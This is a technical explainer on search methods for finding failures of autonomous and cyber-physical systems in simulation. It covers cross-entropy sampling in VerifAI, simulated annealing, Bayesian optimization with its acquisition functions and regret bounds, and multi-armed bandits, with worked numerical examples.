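VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler keeps a separate table of probabilities for each parameter. As Viswanadha and colleagues describe, it splits the parameter's range into equal buckets, picks a bucket according to the current probabilities, and then picks a point inside it. By default, Scenic's source code sets up five buckets with a probability of 0.2 each, and it gives a discrete parameter one probability per value. The sampler receives a score after every simulation instead of waiting for a batch. Positive scores, which indicate safe runs, leave the probabilities unchanged, even when the run came close to failure.

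An update of this kind is easy to work out by hand. Suppose fog density ranges from 0 to 100, and a simulation with a density of 70 produces a counterexample. The value lies in the fourth bucket, and a maximum-likelihood fit to this one scenario would give that bucket a probability of 1. If the old distribution keeps a weight of 0.9 and the new fit gets 0.1, then

$$p_4 = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.28, \qquad p_1 = p_2 = p_3 = p_5 = 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18.$$

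In the tutorial's notation this is $\alpha = 0.1$, well below the recommended range, but the fit here uses one scenario rather than a set of elites.

The sampler does this for every parameter at once. Suppose the system fails exactly when three parameters each lie in one particular bucket. The search then speeds up as follows:

| Counterexamples so far | Probability of each critical bucket | Chance that the next run fails | Expected wait for the next failure |
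|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.8% | 125 runs |
| 1 | 0.280 | 2.2% | 46 runs |
| 2 | 0.352 | 4.4% | 23 runs |
| 3 | 0.417 | 7.2% | 14 runs |
| 4 | 0.475 | 10.7% | 9 runs |

The bucketed sampler takes about 217 simulations on average to find five counterexamples, compared with 625 for uniform sampling. But it samples uniformly until it finds the first one, so it doesn't help a tester who wants only one counterexample. The elite version can improve its sampling before it finds any counterexamples, by following a trend among safe scenarios.

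In a test by Viswanadha and colleagues, a vehicle drove towards a four-way intersection along with five other cars, and a run counted as a violation only if the vehicle came within 5 metres of all five. The cross-entropy sampler found no counterexample. It probably never received a negative score, which would have left it with nothing to learn from.

A tester can get feedback earlier by tightening the requirement during the search. For example, a monitor that demands 8 metres of separation instead of 5 gives near misses a negative score, and the tester can filter them out afterwards. The tester can also start from a non-uniform distribution, which Fremont and colleagues suggest for engineers who already suspect where a failure lies. In Scenic, `VerifaiParameter.withPrior(Normal(10, 3))` starts the search from a bell curve around 10, which VerifAI approximates with buckets. If the prior gives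 the critical bucket a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2, the search finds the first counterexample three times as fast, but if the suspicion is wrong, it takes longer than uniform sampling.

Fremont and colleagues also had a use for the cross-entropy sampler's distribution in retraining. Engineers need many examples of a rare failure to retrain a neural network on it. The sampler can produce a distribution concentrated on that failure from the general Scenic program used for testing, so engineers don't have to write a new program for it.

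When a system can fail in several ways, concentrating on one makes the others harder to find. Suppose a second violating region needs a different bucket for each of the three parameters, and the first 20 counterexamples all come from the first region. Each of the second region's buckets then has a probability of $0.2 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.024$, and the chance of hitting all three drops from 1 in 125 to about 1 in 70,000. VerifAI's multi-armed bandit sampler uses the same buckets but favours those it has seldom tried.

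### Parameters that interact

VerifAI's sampler draws each parameter independently, so its distribution over scenarios is a product:

$$f(\theta) = f_1(\theta_1)\, f_2(\theta_2) \cdots f_d(\theta_d).$$

Such a distribution can favor thick fog and slow cars, but it can't make the car slower as the fog gets thicker. In the earlier example of the diagonal strip $|x-y| < 0.05$, two cars collide because they reach a junction at nearly the same time. These collisions occur at almost every value of $x$ and of $y$. Fitting the distribution to counterexamples from the whole strip therefore leaves both tables nearly uniform, and about 10% of simulations fail, as before.

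Early counterexamples may instead happen to push both parameters towards the same bucket. The strip fills 44% of the small square where these two buckets meet, so many more simulations fail. But that square contains only 18% of the violating region, and from the resulting table of failures, collisions would seem to happen only at certain arrival times, when the real cause is the difference between the two arrival times.

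A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can represent the diagonal. Its maximum-likelihood fit, which Moss (2020), in *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization*, uses in step 3, is the mean and covariance of the $m$ elites:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \theta_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m (\theta_i - \mu)(\theta_i - \mu)^\top.$$

Suppose the four elites in the strip are (0.2, 0.24), (0.4, 0.36), (0.6, 0.64) and (0.8, 0.76). The Gaussian fitted to them has mean (0.5, 0.5), variances 0.05 and 0.0436, and covariance 0.046, which gives a correlation of 0.985. About three quarters of the draws from this Gaussian land in the strip, and they spread along most of its length.

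Correlations take more data to estimate, because a covariance matrix for ten parameters has 55 separate entries. A fit to only five elites also produces a degenerate matrix, so all later draws lie in a four-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional space.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a related method that handles small batches better. It also draws a batch from a Gaussian, ranks the results and shifts the mean towards the best. But it blends each new covariance estimate with the previous ones, so a few elites can't remove nearly all the distribution's spread in some directions. For $d$ parameters, it draws $4 + \lfloor 3 \ln d \rfloor$ scenarios per batch by default, which is ten when $d = 10$, but it needs many batches to learn the correlations between parameters.

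CMA-ES also measures the spread of the elites from the old mean, whereas cross-entropy measures it from the new one. Suppose the search has one parameter, currently distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and robustness keeps falling as the parameter decreases. If the elites are −0.8, −1.0 and −1.2, both methods move the mean to about −1. The elites' standard deviation around the new mean is 0.16, so an unsmoothed cross-entropy search would shrink to a sixth of its width even though robustness is lower still beyond the elites. Their spread around the old mean is 1.01, so CMA-ES would keep searching about as widely as before. CMA-ES controls its overall step size separately, taking longer steps when successive moves point the same way.

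CMA-ES is not among VerifAI's six samplers. Viswanadha and colleagues list an analysis of the covariance between parameters as future work.

### Cross-entropy with few simulations

Moss tried to make the cross-entropy method work with 50 to 100 evaluations. The standard method fits each new distribution only to the latest elites and discards the other results. Moss's variant first fits a Gaussian process to the simulated scenarios as a surrogate, which also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It then draws ten times as many candidates as the evaluation limit allows it to simulate, scores them with the surrogate, and adds the best to the elites. It also runs a short cross-entropy search on the surrogate around each simulated elite. Another variant samples from a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single one, so that the search can follow several promising regions at once.

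The test was a synthetic function of two inputs with many local minima and one global minimum. Moss ran each variant with 50 random seeds and measured how far the best point was from the global minimum on average:

| Start of the search | Evaluations | Standard method | With surrogate | With surrogate and mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| centred on the global minimum | 100 | 23.5 | 12.2 | 16.9 |
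| centred far away | 100 | 138.9 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| centred on the global minimum | 50 | 43.1 | 17.2 | 22.2 |

The far start was 71 units from the minimum, so the standard method finished about twice as far from the minimum as the centre of its first batch was. The surrogate variant took up to 12 seconds of computing time per search and the standard method took a twentieth of a second, a negligible difference when one simulation takes a minute. Splitting the budget evenly across rounds worked best, although Moss had expected that using more of it in early rounds, when the distribution is widest, would help. The study used no simulator, and results on a function of two inputs are weak evidence about a driving scenario with ten parameters.

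### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. At each step, it proposes a random change to the current scenario and simulates the result. If robustness falls, the search moves to the new scenario. If it rises by $\Delta$, the search still moves with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = e^{-\Delta/T}.$$

This is the Metropolis rule. The algorithm lowers the temperature $T$ as the search goes on. Accepting some worse scenarios lets the search escape a local minimum, a scenario that scores better than its neighbours but isn't a failure.

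Suppose a taxiing plane stays within its 1.5-metre limit by 0.3 metres in the current scenario and by 0.5 metres in the proposed one, an increase of 0.2. At a temperature of 0.2, the search accepts the safer scenario with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%. At a temperature of 0.02, the probability is $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, so the search is effectively a pure descent.

The temperature has to match the units of robustness. If the monitor measured in feet, the same increase would be 0.66, and at a temperature of 0.2 the acceptance probability would be under 4%. The elite version of cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because changing the units doesn't change the ranking of the scenarios.

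If the temperature stays fixed and each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the search eventually visits scenarios in proportion to $e^{-\rho(\theta)/T}$. At a temperature of 0.2, it spends about 2.7 times as long in a scenario with a robustness of 0.3 as in one with 0.5. Lower temperatures concentrate the search on the lowest values but slow its movement between local minima. Gradual cooling lets the search move between minima more easily early on and concentrate on the lowest values later.

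### What the convergence theorem guarantees

In 1988, Bruce Hajek proved exactly how slow the cooling must be. Define the depth of a local minimum as the smallest climb that leads out of it to a lower point, and let $d^*$ be the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't global. Hajek considered a finite set of scenarios and the schedule

$$T_k = \frac{c}{\ln(k+1)}$$

at step $k$. Under mild conditions on the proposals, the probability that the current scenario is a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if $c \ge d^*$.

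The acceptance rule shows why. At step $k$, the search accepts a climb of height $d$ with probability

$$e^{-d/T_k} = (k+1)^{-d/c}.$$

If $c \ge d$, these probabilities sum to infinity, and the search keeps getting chances to escape. If $c < d$, their sum is finite, and the search may stay stuck forever.

This schedule is far too slow for a simulator. Suppose $d^* = 1$ metre and $c = 1$. After 180 simulations, the temperature is still 0.19. At one minute per simulation, reaching 0.1 takes about 22,000 simulations, or 15 days, and reaching 0.05 takes about 485 million, or more than 900 years. A tester also doesn't know $d^*$, since the system is a black box.

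Practical schedules cool much faster. Multiplying the temperature by 0.95 after each simulation brings it down to 1% of its starting value in 90 steps. The probabilities of escape then have a finite sum, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. This loss is small for falsification, because uniform sampling also finds any violating region of positive size with probability 1 if it runs forever, and it needs no cooling schedule. A tester who chooses simulated annealing relies on low robustness leading to violations within the budget, which the theorem does not guarantee.

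### Annealing in falsification tools

Falsification has long used random walks guided by robustness. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* (Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues) described a random walk over a system's inputs that favours lower robustness. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) reported that robustness-guided search falsified requirements more consistently than uniform sampling on complex system models.

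S-TaLiRo, a falsification toolbox for MATLAB, offers simulated annealing alongside cross-entropy and ant-colony optimization, according to *Stochastic Local Search*. Its Python successor, Ψ-TaLiRo (also written Psy-TaLiRo), uses SciPy's dual annealing routine. This routine is a generalised form of simulated annealing with an optional local search, and its proposals include occasional long jumps. To stop at the first counterexample, the user sets `min_cost=0.0`, which ends the search as soon as a score is zero or less, according to Ψ-TaLiRo's *Optimizers*.

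Long jumps help because ordinary annealing depends heavily on where it starts. Dang (2018) says the same of a group of methods that includes simulated annealing and CMA-ES, and proposes first using a global search to find promising starting points. Majumdar and colleagues similarly began annealing from the five worst collisions among their Halton tests. Restarting from a new point is another remedy. But even from a good starting point, annealing compares only two scores at a time, and after 180 simulations it has used none of the other results to predict where the next failure might be.

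## How does Bayesian optimization choose the next simulation?

Bayesian optimization uses the results of all earlier simulations to choose the next one. It fits a surrogate to the robustness values measured so far. For any untested scenario, the surrogate gives a predicted robustness and a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. An acquisition function combines the two into a score for each candidate scenario. The sampler simulates the candidate with the best score, adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats.

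The surrogate needs some initial data. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, choose the first simulations by Latin hypercube sampling and give a rule of thumb of two to five per parameter. By that rule, ten parameters need 20 to 50 initial simulations, and 50 is more than a quarter of a budget of 180.

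### The surrogate

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown robustness values as random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. The prior mean is the prediction before any simulation, and the kernel $k(\theta, \theta')$ is the covariance between the robustness values of two scenarios. A common kernel is the squared exponential:

$$k(\theta,\theta') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{(\theta_i-\theta_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right).$$

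Here $\sigma_f$ sets how much robustness varies overall. The length scale $\ell_i$ sets how far parameter $i$ must move for the robustness values before and after the move to be only weakly correlated.

Let $y$ be the list of measured robustness values, $K$ the matrix of covariances between the simulated scenarios, $k_\theta$ the list of covariances between a new scenario $\theta$ and the simulated ones, and $s^2$ the variance of the measurement noise. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction and its variance are

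$$\mu(\theta) = k_\theta^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(\theta) = k(\theta,\theta) - k_\theta^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} k_\theta.$$

The first formula is a weighted sum of the measured scores $y$. The second doesn't contain $y$, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends only on which scenarios were simulated.

Suppose the only parameter is the gap between two cars, $\sigma_f$ is 3, the length scale is 10 metres, and there is no noise. A single simulation has given a robustness of 4. The formulas then reduce to $\mu = 4r$ and $\sigma = 3\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation with the simulated scenario:

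| Distance from the simulated gap | Correlation $r$ | Predicted robustness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 m | 0.88 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 m | 0.61 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 m | 0.14 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Far from the data, the surrogate's prediction returns to the prior mean. A prior mean of zero is pessimistic when the score is robustness, because zero is the border between passing and failing, so the surrogate assigns every unexplored scenario a 50% chance of violation. Subtracting the average measured score before fitting the surrogate avoids this.

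Awasthi and colleagues choose the length scales, $\sigma_f$ and $s$ by maximising the log marginal likelihood, which is the log of the probability density that the Gaussian process gives to the measured scores. With $C = K + s^2 I$, it is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top C^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log |C| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term penalises settings that fit the scores badly, and the second penalises settings so flexible that they would fit almost anything.

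### Acquisition functions

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would undercut the lowest robustness so far, $\rho_{\text{best}}$, counting a result that doesn't undercut it as zero. For a Gaussian prediction it has a closed form:

$$\text{EI}(\theta) = \bigl(\rho_{\text{best}} - \mu\bigr)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\rho_{\text{best}} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

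where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\phi$ is its density.

Suppose the best robustness so far is 2. Candidate A has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and candidate B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. For A, $z = -1$ and

$$\text{EI} = -0.5 \times 0.159 + 0.5 \times 0.242 \approx 0.04.$$

For B, $z = -0.67$ and

$$\text{EI} = -2 \times 0.252 + 3 \times 0.319 \approx 0.45.$$

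The sampler simulates B, although its predicted robustness is worse, because B could turn out far lower than 2 and A could not.

The lower confidence bound is simpler. The sampler picks the candidate with the lowest value of

$$\text{LCB}(\theta) = \mu(\theta) - \kappa\,\sigma(\theta).$$

With $\kappa = 2$, the bounds are 1.5 for A and −2 for B, so the method chooses B again. With $\kappa = 0.5$, they are 2.25 and 2.5, so it chooses A. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) increases $\kappa$ with the number of simulations $j$, using $\kappa = \sqrt{0.125 \ln(2j+1)}$. Under this schedule, the method would choose A up to the eighth simulation and B from the ninth.

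Thompson sampling draws one random function from the Gaussian process and simulates the scenario where that function is lowest. The draws vary most in uncertain regions, so the lowest point sometimes falls there. The method therefore balances exploration and exploitation without an explicit formula for the trade-off.

### Any value below zero will do

Expected improvement comes from ordinary optimization, where a lower value is always better. A falsification search ends as soon as robustness drops below zero, which suggests a different criterion, the probability of violation:

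$$P(\rho(\theta) < 0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu(\theta)}{\sigma(\theta)}\right).$$

A third candidate, C, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, shows how far the criteria can diverge:

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | LCB with $\kappa = 2$ | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.45 | −2 | 9.1% |
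| C | 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.04% |

Expected improvement is highest for C, which will almost certainly halve the best score but is very unlikely to be a counterexample. B is over 200 times as likely to be a counterexample, which would end the search.

Ramezani and colleagues tested targets of this kind. They ran Bayesian optimization with the probability of falling below 0, and also below −1, and compared both with Thompson sampling and the lower confidence bound. These four versions used local surrogates, which cover only a box around the best scenario so far. The comparison also included standard Bayesian optimization with one surrogate for the whole space, and a method without any optimization that alternates between corners of the parameter space and uniform random points. The table gives the falsification rate within 1,000 simulations and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations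 in successful searches:

| Benchmark (parameters) | Standard | Local, Thompson | Local, LCB | Local, below 0 | Local, below −1 | Corners and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static switched system (2) | 100% (52) | 35% (803) | 55% (282) | 0% | 30% (257) | 100% (121) |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance (3) | 25% (685) | 70% (515) | 70% (303) | 85% (337) | 80% (356) | 5% (767) |
| Neural controller for a levitating magnet (3) | 35% (230) | 10% (343) | 15% (570) | 5% (135) | 5% (191) | 0% |
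| Delta-sigma modulator (4) | 100% (108) | 95% (156) | 90% (124) | 95% (122) | 95% (149) | 0% |
| Line of five cars (40) | 0% | 45% (620) | 95% (717) | 0% | 60% (808) | 0% |

Aiming below zero did best on the F-16 and failed completely on the switched system and the line of cars. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 searches per entry. With that few searches, its lead of 15 percentage points on the F-16 could be chance, but a gap between 0% and 95% could not. The probability of violation is only as accurate as the surrogate's standard deviations. Candidate B's 9.1% comes from the tail of a Gaussian, where a wrong length scale distorts the estimate most.

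A tester may also know in advance where violations are likely. They often lie at the edges of the input ranges, for example at full throttle. To use such knowledge, Ramezani and colleagues multiplied the acquisition function in simulation $j$ by $\pi(\theta)^{c/j}$, where $\pi$ is a prior distribution over the location of the failure and $c$ expresses confidence in it. Their prior gave the outer quarters of each range four times the weight of the inner ones. If $c = 10$, the outer quarters still get 4 times the weight in the tenth simulation but only 1.15 times in the hundredth, so the influence of a wrong prior fades. On an automatic-transmission requirement with eight parameters, the prior raised the falsification rate of Bayesian optimization from 65% to 100% and cut the mean number of simulations from 322 to 55. On the levitating magnet, however, the rate fell from 35% to 25%.

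Users who want a table of varied failures need another criterion, because after the first counterexample, the scenarios with the highest probability of violation are its immediate neighbours. A criterion from reliability engineering picks the scenario with the lowest $|\mu(\theta)|/\sigma(\theta)$. This places simulations near the border of the violating region, on both sides, and so maps its shape. Another option is to penalise candidates that resemble failures already found. *AutoODD* (2025) describes such a penalty in searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave, and suggests using it for physical systems too.

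Awasthi and colleagues searched for separate failure clusters in a motion planner that overtakes or follows slower traffic on a straight two-lane highway. With Thompson sampling, the search needed 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid over the same parameters. A grid is a weak baseline because the number of simulations it needs multiplies with each added parameter, and uniform sampling would have been a more informative comparison. The search could also stop once it had found every cluster the grid had revealed, which is impossible for a system whose failures are still unknown.

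### When the surrogate misleads

The squared exponential kernel assumes that robustness changes smoothly, but the robustness of a learned system can change abruptly. Suppose a network fails to detect traffic cones only when the car behind them has a hue between 0.29 and 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness is −2 inside this band and 6 at all other hues. Simulations at hues of 0.25 and 0.35 have both scored 6. With $\sigma_f = 3$ and a length scale of 0.2, the surrogate predicts a robustness of 6.2 at a hue of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A violation there would be 47 standard deviations below the prediction, so every acquisition function above selects a different hue for the next simulation. Uniform sampling takes 50 simulations on average to hit the band.

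Jumps also occur when a small change decides whether one car hits another, or whether a controller switches modes. If the sampler does land on the far side of a jump, the refitted model needs a short length scale or a lot of noise to account for two very different scores at neighbouring points. This setting then applies to the whole parameter space, including regions where robustness is smooth. The kernel depends only on the difference between two scenarios, so it can't represent a function that is steep near one speed and flat near another. Ramezani and colleagues add that robustness can be constant over large regions, where standard Bayesian optimization has difficulty learning anything credible. One remedy, used by the Part-X algorithm, is to divide the parameter space and fit a separate Gaussian process in each part, so that robustness only has to be continuous locally.

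Even for a smooth function, the surrogate can mislead if its length scale is wrong. In the example of the gap between two cars, a length scale of 10 metres gives a 43% probability of violation for a scenario 20 metres away from the only simulation. With the same data, a length scale of 50 metres gives 0.07%. A handful of initial simulations can easily support either length scale, and if the longer one is used, the sampler skips a region it has never tested.

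Noise arises when the same scenario parameters can produce different runs, for instance because Scenic draws the intersection at random. Suppose $\sigma_f = 3$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a single run scores −0.2. The surrogate's estimate of that scenario's average robustness is then −0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.95, so there is a 42% chance that the average is positive. The run is still a valid counterexample if the tester can replay it with the same random seed, but most runs with similar parameters may be safe.

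The computation needed for fitting grows with the cube of the number of simulations, $n$, because the formulas invert an $n \times n$ matrix. A fit to 1,500 simulations takes almost 600 times as much computation as a fit to 180. If each simulation takes only milliseconds, a tester may do better to use the fitting time to run more simulations.

### One surrogate per part of the requirement

Some of the roughness comes from the requirement itself, since the minimum in "and" and the maximum in "or" put a kink in robustness wherever two values cross, even if each of them is smooth. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, therefore fit a separate Gaussian process to each atomic predicate, meaning each single inequality in the requirement. For predicate $i$ they compute a lower confidence bound $l_i(\theta) = \mu_i(\theta)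 - \beta^{1/2}\sigma_i(\theta)$. They then combine the bounds with the same minima and maxima $\mathcal{T}$ that define the robustness of the whole requirement, and simulate

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{T}\bigl(l_1(\theta), \dots, l_q(\theta)\bigr).$$

Suppose one predicate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, another has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\beta^{1/2} = 2$. The lower bounds are −1 and 1. If the requirement joins the predicates with "and", the combined bound is −1, so the scenario is worth simulating. If it joins them with "or", the combined bound is 1, because both predicates would have to fail.

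Their simplest test was to minimise $\max(\sin w + 0.65, \cos w + 0.65)$ for $w$ between 0 and 10. The function is negative only between about 3.85 and 4.00, or 1.6% of the range. Each search started from five random points. With separate models for sine and cosine, all 15 searches settled on the minimum after about 5 further evaluations. With one model for the maximum, the searches needed over 35 evaluations, and 5 of the 15 had not found the minimum after 50. Uniform sampling would hit the negative region in 58% of searches with the same 55 evaluations, so fitting the single model, which succeeded in 67%, gave little benefit.

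Ghosh and colleagues then tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with 200 simulations per search and ten searches per method. One controller moved a robot arm to a target, with six uncertain parameters such as the target's position and disturbances to the arm's velocity. The arm had to reach the target or avoid unnecessary rotation. Separate models found more counterexamples than a single model in every search, and random sampling found none in three of the ten searches.

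The other task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill, with five uncertain parameters and a requirement of the form "$\mu_1$ or ($\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$)". For one of two controllers, the single model found fewer counterexamples than random sampling because it fitted the combined function badly. The lowest robustness averaged −0.54 with separate models, −0.39 with the single model and −0.04 with random sampling. The second controller gave a similar but less drastic result. These experiments counted counterexamples within a fixed budget, so they don't show how soon each method found its first counterexample.

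Using a separate surrogate for each predicate removes only the kinks that come from joining predicates with "and" and "or". It doesn't remove kinks or jumps within a predicate. In another test, a car had to stop before an obstacle, and the predicate was the smallest distance between them over the whole run. Taking the minimum over time can create kinks in that predicate, and a failed detection can cause a jump.

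### Requirements on different scales

Engineers often join several requirements with "and", since one simulation can be checked against all of them. Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos (2021), in *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements*, point out that one requirement can then mask another. For example, a vehicle might have to keep its speed below 20 miles per hour and its engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute. If its top speed is 10 miles per hour, the robustness is 10 whether the engine peaks at 3,000 or 3,900 revolutions per minute, so the score doesn't show that the second run came closer to a violation.

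Their algorithm, minBO, fits one Gaussian process per requirement. It finds the scenario with the highest expected improvement for each, always relative to the lowest score of any requirement so far, and simulates the best of these scenarios. They compared it with standard Bayesian optimization in 50 searches of up to 300 simulations:

| System | Method | Searches that found a violation | Mean simulations when successful |
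|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | minBO | 48 of 50 | 69 |
| Automatic transmission | standard | 49 of 50 | 66 |
| F-16 autopilot | minBO | 50 of 50 | 16 |
| F-16 autopilot | standard | 38 of 50 | 24 |

The three transmission requirements all limit speed and have similar scales, so none masks another and the methods perform equally well. On the F-16, whose requirements have very different scales, standard Bayesian optimization used about 119 simulations per counterexample, counting its failed searches at their full 300 simulations. That is seven times as many as minBO used.

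Units still influence minBO's choice. Suppose the lowest score so far is 5. An engine-speed requirement with a predicted robustness of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000 has an expected improvement of 84. A road-speed requirement with a predicted robustness of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of 1.2, even though its robustness is about three times as likely to fall below 5. Dividing each robustness value by the typical size for that requirement would make the comparison fairer.

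With many requirements, fitting a surrogate for each becomes expensive. Khandait (2022), in *Inside the Box*, trains a classifier on the earlier simulations to predict which requirement has the lowest robustness in a given scenario, and fits Gaussian processes only for the $k$ most promising requirements. The acquisition function is then a weighted sum of their expected improvements:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{EI}_i(\theta)\, p_i(\theta), \qquad p_i(\theta) = \frac{P(\rho_i(\theta) < \rho_{\text{best}})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(\rho_j(\theta) < \rho_{\text{best}})}.$$

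If two requirements have a 30% and a 10% chance of scoring below the current best, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A scenario that puts several requirements at risk can therefore be chosen over one that puts a single requirement at slightly greater risk. minBO doesn't allow this because it selects only one requirement.

ConBO-LS, the large-scale version of conjunctive Bayesian optimization, also selects a promising subset of requirements and accounts for dependencies between them. In the yearly competition, as *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes, it joins all the requirements for a system, ten for the automatic transmission, and simulates 100 initial scenarios. When it finds a violation of a requirement, it drops that requirement and continues with the rest. The whole set shares a budget of 1,500 simulations, while other tools may use 1,500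 for each requirement. For a single requirement with no parts, ConBO-LS is ordinary Bayesian optimization.

### What regret bounds guarantee

Bayesian optimization has convergence theorems, which usually bound the regret. This is the total amount by which the simulated scenarios exceed the true minimum $\rho^*$:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(\rho(\theta_t) - \rho^*\bigr).$$

If a counterexample exists, a small enough regret would guarantee that the search finds one. When $R_T/T$ is less than $-\rho^*$, the average robustness of the $T$ simulations is negative, so at least one of them is a violation.

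For the lower confidence bound, Srinivas, Krause and colleagues proved in 2012 that, with high probability, $R_T$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{T \beta_T \gamma_T}$. Here $\beta_T$ is the square of the multiplier $\kappa$, and $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ simulations can provide about the function. For the squared exponential kernel, $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $(\log T)^{d+1}$, so the average regret $R_T/T$ tends to zero. But for ten parameters and 180 simulations, $(\log T)^{d+1}$ is about 74 million. The bound on the average regret is then around 640 before multiplying by the constant and $\sqrt{\beta_T}$, which is too large to be useful if robustness is a distance of a few dozen metres.

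The theorems also require the function to be regular enough for the kernel. Ghosh and colleagues assume that each predicate has a norm of at most $B_i$ in the function space that belongs to its kernel, and use the multiplier

$$\beta_n^{1/2} = \sum_i B_i + 4s\sqrt{1 + \ln(1/\delta) + \sum_i I_i},$$

where $I_i$ is the information that the simulations so far provide about predicate $i$. If the combined lower bound is then positive everywhere, the system has no counterexample in the parameter space, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A tester of a black box doesn't know $B_i$, however, and for a discontinuous function no finite value is large enough. Any function $f$ with norm at most $B$ satisfies

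$$|f(\theta) - f(\theta')| \le B\sqrt{k(\theta,\theta) - 2k(\theta,\theta') + k(\theta',\theta')}.$$

The square root shrinks to zero as the two scenarios approach each other, so $f$ can't jump.

In the example of the overlooked cones, robustness drops by 8 at the edge of the band of hues. If the drop happened over a hue difference of 0.001, the square root would be 0.015 and $B$ would have to be at least 533. If it happened over 0.0001, $B$ would have to be ten times larger. With a multiplier of 533, the bound at a hue of 0.30 falls from 6.2 to about −64, so the sampler would no longer rule the scenario out. But the standard deviation would outweigh the predicted robustness almost everywhere, so the sampler would go wherever it had simulated least, much like a passive sampler.

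## When should a search explore, exploit or restart?

Every active sampler has to choose in some form between exploiting, which means simulating more scenarios like those that failed or nearly failed, and exploring regions it has rarely tried. In Bayesian optimization, the multiplier $\kappa$ controls how often the search tries uncertain scenarios instead of promising ones. A search can also abandon its current position and restart elsewhere.

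How much a search should explore depends on the tester's goal. Suppose half of the runs in thick fog fail, and 5% of the runs in heavy rain fail for an unrelated reason. A tester who wants as many counterexamples as possible should simulate only fog once the search has learned these two rates. A tester who wants different kinds of failure should move on from fog after a few counterexamples and expect to need about 20 runs in heavy rain to find the first failure there. A tester who needs only one counterexample stops at the first failure, so the search can exploit only by testing scenarios close to the safe runs with the lowest robustness.

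The standard model of this dilemma is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms that pay out at unknown rates. *Bandits attack function optimization* (2026) separates two goals: earning the largest total reward, and identifying the best arm by the end, regardless of what the earlier pulls earned. Collecting many counterexamples resembles the first goal, and looking for a single one is closer to the second. According to *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration*, a gambler who instead wants to pull the arms in proportion to a target distribution needs hardly any deliberate exploration. A tester who wants failures from every region, in proportion to how common they are there, is in a similar position, because such a search already keeps visiting every region.

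### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound (UCB) is the highest success rate that an arm could plausibly have, given its record so far. The UCB rule pulls the arm with the highest bound:

$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}}.$$

Here $T_j$ is the number of times arm $j$ has been pulled, $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of those pulls that succeeded, and $t$ is the total number of pulls across all arms. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as arm $j$ is pulled and grows slowly while other arms are pulled. By Hoeffding's inequality, for a given number of pulls, the arm's true success rate exceeds $Q_j$ with probability at most $1/t^4$.

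Suppose a search has run 100 simulations. One arm has produced 10 counterexamples in 50 visits, and another has produced none in 5. Their scores are

$$0.2 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 100}{50}} \approx 0.63 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 100}{5}} \approx 1.36,$$

so the rule picks the arm that has never failed. If these are the only two in contention and the second keeps producing safe runs, the rule visits it 19 times in a row before going back. Those 19 runs would have yielded about four counterexamples in the first arm. That is a real loss for someone collecting failures, and a fair price for someone who wants to know whether the second arm contains any.

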